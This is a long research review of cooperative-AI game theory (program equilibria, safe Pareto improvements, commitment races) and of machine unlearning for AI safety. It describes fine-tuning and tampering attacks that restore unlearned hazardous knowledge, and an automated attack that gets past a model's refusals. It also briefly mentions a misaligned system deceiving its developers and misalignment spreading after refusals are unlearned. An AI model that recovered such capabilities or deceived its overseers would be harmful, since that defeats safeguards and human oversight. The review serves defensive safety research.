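In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, each gets 3. If player A submits any other program, player B's program defects, so A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Game theorists call this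 a program equilibrium.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against one that follows the same rule but has an extra space or a different variable name. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds managed by AI systems, whose programs could never match because each contains code specific to its own causes. The designers would have to agree on the exact code in advance, and if they can do that, they have already solved much of the problem.

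One repair is to replace the comparison with a proof. Barasz and colleagues (2014) and Critch (2019) use programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The programs can prove this if-then claim from their code, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove S, and both cooperate. Their code can be quite different as long as each program can prove what it needs about the other.

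Another repair, by Oesterheld (2019), uses simulation. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a 1% chance of ending the chain with cooperation. The chain has about 100 levels on average, and every program in it then copies that cooperation. Against this program, a player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. The method requires being able to run the other program, which need not be identical or easy to reason about formally.

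Simulation also changes what the simulated agent should do. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one player can send $10 to another, who receives $30 and may return some of it. Ordinarily the second player would keep everything, so the first would send nothing. But if the second player thinks it might be a simulation that the first is running as a test, the second has a reason to return money, because otherwise the real second player will never receive any. How much it should return depends on the probability it assigns to being simulated, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate such probabilities.

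Very similar agents might cooperate without reading each other's code. In an example Clifton takes from Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people each choose between giving every other participant $2 and keeping $5 for themselves. Each person gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone keeps. Causal decision theory recommends keeping, because one person's choice doesn't affect the others, but evidential decision theory can recommend giving, because if the participants think alike, choosing to give is evidence that the others will too. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, but their arguments are little help in training an agent.

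The equilibria described so far show that cooperation is possible, but agents may not reach it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, experiments with standard learning algorithms have ended in mutual defection in both repeated games and program games. Clifton adds that an agent's published code may not be what controls it. In his example, two robots have to press buttons, and a robot's code can return "cooperate" while its finger presses "defect".

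### Disclosing private information on conditions

Reading the other agent's decision procedure doesn't help much if the conflict is about a fact that only one of them knows. In the war example, a strong and a weak country that knew each other's strength could divide the territory 90 to 10. But the weak country gains by bluffing, and the strong one may have to reveal its weapons to prove its strength, which would help its rival counter them.

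In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let an agent commit to revealing private information only if the other agent has made a suitable commitment. For example, a country could agree to let a rival inspect its arsenal if the rival does the same and accepts a settlement based on what they both find. Neither has to go first and risk exploitation. They proved that, under certain conditions, such commitments can support outcomes that could not be made better for everyone, even once all the private information is known.

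The main objection, raised in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), is that this work requires agents to reveal their models' source code, which companies may refuse to do, and that it may lead to incompatible commitments. Clifton's agenda suggests a partial solution. Agents might disclose a single relevant fact using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This would protect trade secrets, but someone would still have to turn a claim such as "this country is strong" into a statement that a computer can check.

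### Safe Pareto improvements

Clifton also discusses a way to make threats less harmful, which he credits to Tobias Baumann. In his example, the target loses 5 by giving in to a threat. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The target then appoints a representative with a surrogate goal, which the representative acts to protect but the target doesn't care about. The threatener loses only 1.9 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal, so a rational threatener will target that goal instead. If the representative refuses, the target loses nothing.

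This works only if the threatener believes that the representative will treat the surrogate goal as real and will give in as often as the target would have. The representative might also protect the surrogate goal with another surrogate, and so on, with each new surrogate making threats a little more attractive.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a more general theory. They asked whether players could change their representatives' instructions in a way that guarantees everyone would be better off, without estimating how the representatives would play. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement. Ordinary agreements often fail because the players disagree about what would happen without one. In Chicken, for example, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss over who goes first.

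*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example of how to get around the disagreement. Two players can each dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede on its own, since swerving always gives it more. But the players can agree beforehand to each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then take the actions listed in the last column.

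| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they do under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots between both daring (5 in 12) and both swerving (7 in 12) |
| 1 writes "dare", 2 "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| 1 writes "swerve", 2 "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
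| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. No player is worse off in any row, so even a driver who is certain of winning has no reason to refuse.

A milder crash would by itself make daring more attractive, but the agreement halves the gain from daring as well as the loss. In the original game, a player who dares gains 2 if the other swerves (5 instead of 3) and loses 10 if the other dares (−9 instead of 1). Under the agreement, the gain is 1 and the loss is 5. In both games, then, daring is worthwhile only if the other player dares with a probability below one-sixth.

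*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes explicit that the guarantee still depends on games with the same structure having corresponding outcomes once players have ruled out clearly bad options. This assumption is natural for agents that care only about payoffs, but less safe for people or language models, which may respond to how someone describes a game or to the size of the stakes. The players also have to choose one improvement when there may be many, and they can disagree about that too. This disagreement seems less dangerous than the original one because every improvement is at least as good for both players as no agreement, but a stubborn player could still hold out for a better one.

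Later work has made these improvements easier to find and carry out. Oesterheld and Conitzer had shown that, under specific assumptions, finding them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for several other versions of the problem. They also found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements considerably more common and larger in randomly generated games. Improvements also exist in almost any game that isn't purely competitive if the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the outcome. However, random games are poor evidence of how often real disputes would allow such improvements.

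*Promises Made, Promises Kept* considers promises that others can check afterwards, so the agents don't have to show each other their code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead uses programs that read each other's code. Each program keeps its original demands but adds a procedure for renegotiating if those demands would lead to a wasteful outcome. In the dispute over the resource, A could demand half and B two-thirds, and they could still avoid getting nothing.

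### Commitment races

Credible commitment would help with many of these problems, and Hammond and colleagues later included difficulties with commitment among their risk factors. But commitments can also serve as threats. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other to swerve or crash. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo described how this could lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit first. If two AI systems each lock in a demand for 70% of a resource before either can check what the other has done, they are heading for a conflict that neither wanted.

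An agent has less reason to delay commitment the more it expects others to commit early. Clifton notes that an agent may hesitate to bind itself if it suspects that its model of the world is wrong, and early in a race its model will be poor. But waiting is safe only if the other side waits too. An agent that studies its rival first may find that the rival has already committed, in which case its best response is to give way.

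Clifton's more promising reply is to change what agents commit to. Instead of demanding everything, an agent could commit to carrying out a threat only if the other agent rejects a particular split. If both use the same bargaining solution, they will name the same split and neither will carry out a threat. Clifton calls this mechanism brittle because it would fail if the agents used different solutions or estimated the payoffs slightly differently. He suggests that agents commit to a procedure of offers and counteroffers instead.

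Transparency could help or harm. It may let a country discover a rival's doomsday device before it is finished, but it also makes some threats work, since throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken is pointless if nobody sees it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* likewise argues that when AI systems can verify each other's code, both aggressive and cooperative commitments become more believable. Clifton also warns that research on credible commitment could make threats more effective. That is a good reason to study renegotiation and careful commitments before building general-purpose commitment devices.

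### Theorems, experiments and remaining gaps

Mathematicians and computer scientists have made the most progress on problems that were already precisely stated. The basic results on program equilibrium are older than both agendas. Since Clifton's agenda appeared, researchers have added theorems on conditional disclosure, safe Pareto improvements and programs that renegotiate. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the work on safe Pareto improvements to someone who chooses which game others will play, such as a market designer. This approach avoids choosing between equilibria, a problem Conitzer and Oesterheld wanted researchers to address directly.

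Experiments with language models have addressed fewer of the listed problems. Tewolde and colleagues' tests of repetition, contracts and mediators bear directly on Clifton's questions about credibility and on Conitzer and Oesterheld's first topic. But the models in these tests could rely on perfect enforcement, and did not have to judge another agent's code or decide whether to reveal a secret. By June 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk was referring readers of Clifton's agenda to a separate agenda on measurement, which set out its plans for empirical work.

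These theorems and experiments leave open how to stop a commitment race between agents that cannot yet observe each other and how to make sure that an agent's actions match the code it has shown. They also leave open Clifton's question of when people find an AI agent's commitments credible, which a company would need to answer to use a surrogate goal to deflect threats from people.

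## Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety (2025)

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove some of a model's abilities, whereas the papers on cooperation and conflict are about how agents will use the abilities they have. Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning can erase the effect of identifiable training data reasonably well, but that it cannot by itself prevent dangerous capabilities, because a model may rebuild them from the harmless knowledge it keeps. They ran no experiments of their own and rely on a mix of earlier studies and reasoning, which varies a great deal from problem to problem.

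### Removing data and controlling capabilities

Data removal has a clear standard of success. Suppose a patient asks a company to delete her medical record from a model's training data. The company could train a new model without the record, but that would be very expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute, and it succeeds if the altered model behaves like the retrained one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define unlearning this way in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The forget set contains the examples whose effect should be removed, and the retain set contains the examples on which the model should still do well.

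This standard doesn't work for capability control. Suppose the company wants to stop its model from helping people break into computer networks. A model retrained without any hacking manuals might still infer how to do this from ordinary programming textbooks. An unlearned model could then match the retrained one perfectly and still be dangerous.

Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. Even for privacy, a company has either deleted a record or not under the law, but existing tests give only the probability that it has. They doubt that removing knowledge can correct a model's values, because those values depend on everything else the model has learned. They are more hopeful about removing what a model knows about its own training and deployment, since a misaligned system could use that knowledge to deceive its developers.

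### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set, and most versions add a term that protects the retain set. In *SIMU* (2025), the combined objective is to minimise −L_f(w) + L_r(w), where L_f and L_r are the average errors on the forget set and the retain set. Each step replaces the weights w with w + η∇L_f(w) − η∇L_r(w), where η is the step size. The middle term makes the answers in the forget set less likely, and the last term keeps the other answers accurate.

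According to Barez and colleagues, gradient ascent may fail to unlearn its target and may also severely damage the model. A prediction with two possible answers shows why. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the answer it should forget, computed from the logit z as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The error is −log p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p), so gradient ascent lowers z with a push of size 1 − p. This push grows as the model forgets, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. In ordinary training, a push of the same size raises z instead, so it fades as p approaches 1.

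Unlearning also degrades other answers because they depend on the same weights. Suppose each step lowers z by a tenth of the push, and a harmless answer starts with a probability of 95% and has its logit fall by 0.3 whenever z falls by 1. After a little under 60 steps, p has fallen from 50% to 1%, and the harmless answer's probability has fallen to about 83%. After 100 steps, p is about 0.01%, which is only slightly better than 1%, but the harmless answer's probability has fallen to about 56%.

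Zhang and colleagues saw this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Without a retain term, its general performance quickly fell to zero and it produced gibberish. According to *ReLearn* (2025), the lost probability may move to the model's second most likely output, which can be as sensitive as the first, or spread over random words.

Zhang and colleagues fixed much of the problem by multiplying the push by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β), where p₀ is the original probability and β is a setting. With β = 1 and p₀ = 0.5, this factor falls from 1 to about 0.04 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the push shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.04. They tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 20 of them, only this method, combined with a retain term, both passed a statistical test of similarity to the retrained model and preserved most of the model's general performance.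 This is encouraging for data removal, but the model had learned the invented biographies in a short round of fine-tuning, and they are probably easier to isolate than facts that appear all over the internet.

### Representation misdirection

Each layer of a language model produces hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that corrupts these hidden states when the text is about a hazardous subject.

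The developer picks a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. At one chosen layer, the forget loss is the average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over hazardous text, where h_new is a hidden state of the model being changed and the number c sets the target's size. The retain loss is the average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over harmless text, where h_old is the original model's hidden state. Fine-tuning minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. Later layers then receive a large, meaningless vector they can't use when the text is hazardous, and nearly the same input as before when it is harmless.

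Li and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions, a rough proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge.

| Model | Biosecurity, before and after (%) | Cybersecurity, before and after (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
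| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

After unlearning, Zephyr-7B did much worse on introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. The overall MMLU score doesn't show this loss of knowledge in areas close to the unlearning target.

Li and colleagues also conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* supports this suspicion. It reports that removing the "junk" RMU adds to the hidden states mostly restored the model's coherence and recovered a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. Barez and colleagues list vulnerability to adversarial fine-tuning as RMU's main weakness. They also cite work suggesting that RMU can fail when the hidden states for hazardous text are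 already larger than the random vector.

### Task vectors, adversarial training and simpler methods

To use a task vector, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, which makes the copy better at what the original should forget. The task vector is w_f − w, where w_f is the copy's weights and w is the original's. The developer then subtracts a multiple of this vector from the original's weights, which gives w − λ(w_f − w). If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.80 to 0.95, setting λ = 1 lowers it to 0.65 and λ = 2 lowers it to 0.50. Barez and colleagues call the method easy to carry out but sensitive to settings such as λ. In a hazardous domain, it also requires the developer to build a more dangerous model first.

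Adversarial training is meant to make unlearning last by attacking the model during unlearning. The developer looks for weights w that minimise the maximum of L(w, δ) over all disturbances δ no larger than some limit ε. Here L is the unlearning loss, and δ may alter the input, the hidden states or the weights themselves. The developer repeatedly finds the disturbance that best restores the knowledge and changes the weights so that it no longer works. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) uses such an adversarial framework with several of the usual forget and retain losses. Barez and colleagues object that research on these methods is at an early stage and that the methods are relatively inefficient. The inefficiency is unsurprising, since every update needs a search for an attack. An attacker might also use a disturbance larger than ε.

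Other options require fewer resources. A developer can edit individual neurons, though the right ones are hard to find, or fine-tune the model to answer "I don't know", which requires new data. The developer can also instruct the model in the prompt not to use certain knowledge, but the weights still contain all of it.

### Evaluation and relearning

The first of the seven open problems is how to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. Barez and colleagues say the model should stop repeating its training examples, and the knowledge should also stay out of reach when someone rephrases the question, modifies the model or attacks it deliberately. They cite several experiments in which researchers recovered supposedly removed knowledge, so this concern is well supported. They also worry that a model might gradually rebuild a capability "through continued operation",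 but this is conjecture. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so it would need a memory or further training to do so.

Tests can make unlearning look more or less effective than it was. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) points out that a model that writes out its reasoning before answering must forget in both its reasoning and its answer. A test that checks only answers would miss some of what remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) adds that a model may have known a fact only vaguely before unlearning, which makes the unlearning look more effective than it was. Conversely, *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) shows that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so an answer that seems to have been hidden in the weights may have come from the test. This weakens some of the evidence that unlearning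 is shallow, but it doesn't explain cases where researchers recovered knowledge just by clearing up the hidden states.

Relearning, the second problem, has the most direct experimental support. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that even loosely related material, in this case public medical articles, can bring unlearned knowledge back. Barez and colleagues conclude that relearning threatens both models with published weights and closed models that customers can fine-tune. The conclusion is much stronger for published weights, because the developer can't control later changes to them. If customers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the developer can unlearn the hazardous knowledge afterwards, before anyone uses the result, as Li and colleagues suggest.

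### Capabilities rebuilt from harmless knowledge

The third problem is central to the paper's argument. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is often local, such as a single fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. For example, a model might reconstruct a way to attack software from basic programming concepts. The capability remains available as long as the contributing pieces are in place, but removing them all would make the model useless for ordinary work.

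*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* cites no experiment in which a model used its remaining knowledge to rebuild a dangerous capability after successful unlearning. A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, shows the mechanism with harmless facts. In its example, a model "forgets" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, so the forgotten fact is easy to deduce.

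*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines this formally. Let K be the set of facts in the model, R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. The method has deeply unlearned a fact k if nobody can deduce k from the remaining facts, K \ U, by the rules in R. If k is missing but someone can still deduce it, the unlearning is superficial. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that TOFU and another common benchmark, MUSE, do not account for this possibility. Its method works backwards from the target fact to find which supporting facts to remove.

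In the Mount Fuji case, deep unlearning requires removing either the fact about the crater or the one about how craters form. Removing the first does little harm, but removing the second damages the model's knowledge of geology. In a dual-use domain, where the same knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses, removing many of the supporting facts will likewise damage useful knowledge. RMU caused such losses in virology and computer security, though partly because it is imprecise, and better methods may do less damage.

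The evidence doesn't yet show that unlearning has an "inherent limitation" here. Deducing one fact from two others is far easier than assembling a long practical procedure, and removing a step that most users couldn't supply themselves can do a lot of good. But the worry becomes more serious as models get better at reasoning. It also applies to filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves the same harmless knowledge behind.

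### Knowledge that is safe only in some hands

Detailed information about a software flaw helps both the people repairing it and the people exploiting it, so unlearning that information deprives both groups of it. Barez and colleagues rank unlearning tasks by how hard it is to trace what must be removed. Specific training examples are easiest, followed by knowledge spread over many examples, then knowledge whose safety depends on who uses it, and finally abilities that no particular example taught. This ordering is plausible, but they present it as a conceptual scheme and don't measure the difficulty of each kind.

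"Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety" also warns that a model that no longer understands security flaws might fail to notice them in new situations. It cites a study of pretraining data, which did not test unlearning, for the broader point that safety may require keeping dangerous knowledge. Computer security scores fall under RMU, which makes the warning about security flaws more credible, but exam questions don't show whether a model writes less secure code.

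Li and colleagues suggest dealing with context outside the model. A developer could give the public an unlearned version and reserve the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. The developer would have to decide whom to trust and protect the original's weights from theft, but would not need a method that makes the same weights provide the knowledge only to some users.

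### Interventions on neurons and representations

Barez and colleagues fear that a change aimed at one concept will affect others, because a capability is spread over much of a network. For example, removing a model's ability to produce harmful content might weaken its grasp of nuance in related but harmless subjects. They offer no measurements. Most of their discussion of the fifth problem is a list of tools that researchers would need, such as ways to change one circuit without disturbing its neighbours, predict how a change will spread, and monitor the model afterwards.

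One candidate is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises existing methods that work on hidden states for disturbing them without regard to features. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes holding chosen features at set values under certain conditions, partly because RMU's weight changes are hard to interpret.

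More precise targeting doesn't guarantee that knowledge is gone. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped it from producing French, but its comprehension of French and general reasoning stayed intact. The intervention had almost none of the wide side effects that people fear, but it left much of the ability in place. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a model might refuse to write a dangerous plan but still be able to correct someone else's.

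### Repeated unlearning

Privacy requests arrive one after another, so a company has to unlearn repeatedly. Barez and colleagues predicted that damage to the model would accumulate, because each round starts from a model weakened by earlier rounds. The studies they cite for sequential requests mostly concern editing facts in a model, a related task. Later experiments on unlearning itself have supported the prediction.

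In *FIT to Forget* (2026), a single removal by gradient ascent did little harm to a model with 8 billion parameters, but after 25 requests its accuracy had fallen rapidly on both the retain set and the forget set. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared sequential unlearning with running each task on a fresh model. At a similar level of forgetting, the sequential version lost more general performance, and the losses grew as the tasks went on. A model that lost 3% of its remaining usefulness with each request would have little more than half left after 20, and the survey *SoK* (2025) notes that the loss per request is often much greater. The survey also notes that most studies use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to the largest ones.

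*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) makes some progress by removing from each new update the part that would interfere with earlier deletions. If g is the planned update and d is a direction of length 1 that would undo an earlier deletion, the corrected update is g − (g·d)d. For example, if g = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the corrected update is (0, 4). The method preserved general performance better than its competitors without weakening the forgetting. However, the correction is accurate only for small steps, and the room for new updates shrinks as more directions are protected.

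Barez and colleagues add that developers will have to revise what they want a model to forget as they discover new forms of a harmful capability. They compare this to repeatedly fixing reward functions that agents have learned to exploit. The comparison is sensible, and it means that unlearning for capability control would cause the same accumulating damage as unlearning for privacy requests.

### Interactions with other safety measures

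The seventh problem contains the paper's most alarming claims and some of its weakest support. Barez and colleagues write that when a model unlearns knowledge about certain weapons, it "may develop new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect". They give no source for this claim. Shortly afterwards they cite a study of how language models relearn removed concepts, but they cite it for a different claim, that models may develop compensatory behaviours that create new risks.

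To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether an unlearned model completes a task by a route that the original did not use, and whether monitors catch the new route less often. The closest evidence is indirect and slightly against the claim. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes damaging the parts of a model that performed simple tasks and then retraining it on the original data. The model relearned its original mechanism, including the role of the damaged parts. This result is weak evidence about a model that has to reach a forbidden goal from other knowledge, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

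*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also warns that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model resistant to further changes. It cites no experiment for this either. Its broader point that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures has more experimental support. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers made models unlearn their refusals on one narrow subject and found that misaligned behaviour could spread to other subjects. Adding retain data from the affected subjects largely reversed this. But these models were unlearning a safety behaviour, so their becoming less safe elsewhere is less surprising than it would be if they had unlearned hazardous facts.

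### Unlearning as one layer of defence

Despite these problems, unlearning can still help when a model's refusals fail. Developers mainly rely on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can get around that training with carefully written prompts. If the dangerous knowledge is gone, a model that stops refusing can't reveal it. Li and colleagues tested this with an automated attack on Yi-34B, using two prompts. The attack overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version. Two prompts and one kind of attack are weak evidence, especially since other researchers recovered knowledge by intervening on the hidden states.

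How much an extra safety measure helps depends on whether it tends to fail in the same attempts as the others. Suppose attackers get past refusals in 10% of attempts and recover the unlearned knowledge in 20%. If the two failures are independent, 2% of attempts succeed at both. If the attempts that get past refusals also tend to recover the knowledge, the figure could be close to 10%. Barez and colleagues are right to treat interactions between safety measures as a separate research problem, although their support for the particular interactions they describe is weak.

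"Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety" recommends that future work either identify specific cases in which unlearning can remove data effectively or develop other approaches to capability control. The first path is reasonable to pursue because an unlearned model can be compared with one retrained without the data, and there has been progress on benchmarks such as TOFU. The second is much broader, and the paper doesn't specify which alternatives deserve priority. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can vet users and screen requests and answers, whatever capabilities the model has. Those controls are easy to bypass once anyone can download the weights, so a lasting way to remove capabilities would be most valuable for open-weight models, where unlearning is also easiest to undo.

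## Experiments on whether unlearned knowledge stays removed

Developers that publish a model's weights need to know how much work it would take to restore the knowledge they removed. Barez and colleagues listed this as an open problem in January 2025, when the evidence already suggested that it took very little. Researchers had recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge that RMU seemed to remove on the WMDP benchmark. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Barez and colleagues also cited a 2024 paper by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, on whether unlearning removes information from the weights, as evidence that unlearned capabilities can resurface.

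### Tampering with a model to test it

Most safety tests look for prompts that make a model reveal what it should not. They can't show what someone could do after downloading the weights, and they may also miss prompts that nobody has thought of yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore used five attacks based on prompts and six that altered a model's weights or hidden states. They used eight methods to make the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, and saved eight versions from each method. They also included one version that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

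The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version of several methods. Guessing scores 25%. The last column shows results on a conversation test, which a model fails if it can no longer write fluently.

| Method | After unlearning (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
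| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues also scored each method by subtracting the loss of general performance from the loss of hazardous knowledge, then dividing by the loss that would reduce the model to guessing. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, lowered WMDP performance by 44 points and general performance by about 1 point, for a score of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. Tamper Attack Resistance lowered WMDP performance by 42 points but general performance by 38, so it scored only 0.09. It was the only method that mostly withstood fine-tuning, but it removed most of the model's general ability.

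The fine-tuning attacks, which took at most 16 steps, restored more than 30 percentage points of WMDP accuracy in every model that was still generally useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. This is strong evidence that these methods hide knowledge rather than removing it, because a model is unlikely to learn that much biology in one step.

The results also matter for models that nobody can download, because a developer could fine-tune its own model briefly to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own attacks, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. However, all 65 models descend from the same one, so they provide much less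 independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

### Why models with the same answers relearn at different speeds

The usual standard for data removal is a model that behaves like one retrained without the data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge would stay out of a model that met this standard almost perfectly. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's answers in both languages.

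Lee and colleagues measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities the two models give each possible next word x. It is zero only if the models give every word the same probability, and here it fell almost to zero. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same answers, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove the ability to multiply and divide.

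A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is g × k, where k holds the knowledge and g determines how much the model uses it. An unlearned model might have k = 1 and g = 0, while a model that never learned the subject has 0.01 for both. Both outputs are practically zero. If we fine-tune both models towards an output of 1, with an error of (1 − gk)²/2 and a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1(1 − gk)k to g and 0.1(1 − gk)g to k. The unlearned model passes an output of 0.5 after 6 steps, since it only has to raise g. The other model needs 48 steps, because both its weights start tiny and each grows in proportion to the other.

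Editing a trained model can leave the unwanted knowledge intact if changing another part of the model is enough to correct its answers. Filtering the training data keeps the model from acquiring that knowledge. Distillation trains a new network only on the old one's outputs, so the new network may not acquire the knowledge either.

### Distillation after unlearning

In practice, developers have no model trained on perfectly filtered data to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted ability, then distilled the unlearned model into a network with random weights. The new models relearned the ability much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

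The outcome of distillation depended on the model being copied. In the arithmetic test, RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. A method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation after RMU also gave weaker resistance. A new network can learn any forbidden knowledge that still shows in the old one's answers, so distillation still requires good unlearning.

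Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model and then repair it. They replace each weight w with (1 − α)w + αβN, where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.5, for example, a weight of 0.80 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. Distillation then restores the useful abilities. A higher α slows relearning of the removed knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

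At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute that retraining would need and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would need little extra compute to unlearn first.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP. Relearning slowed in every setting, but the model's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a longer repair.

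### Filtering the training data

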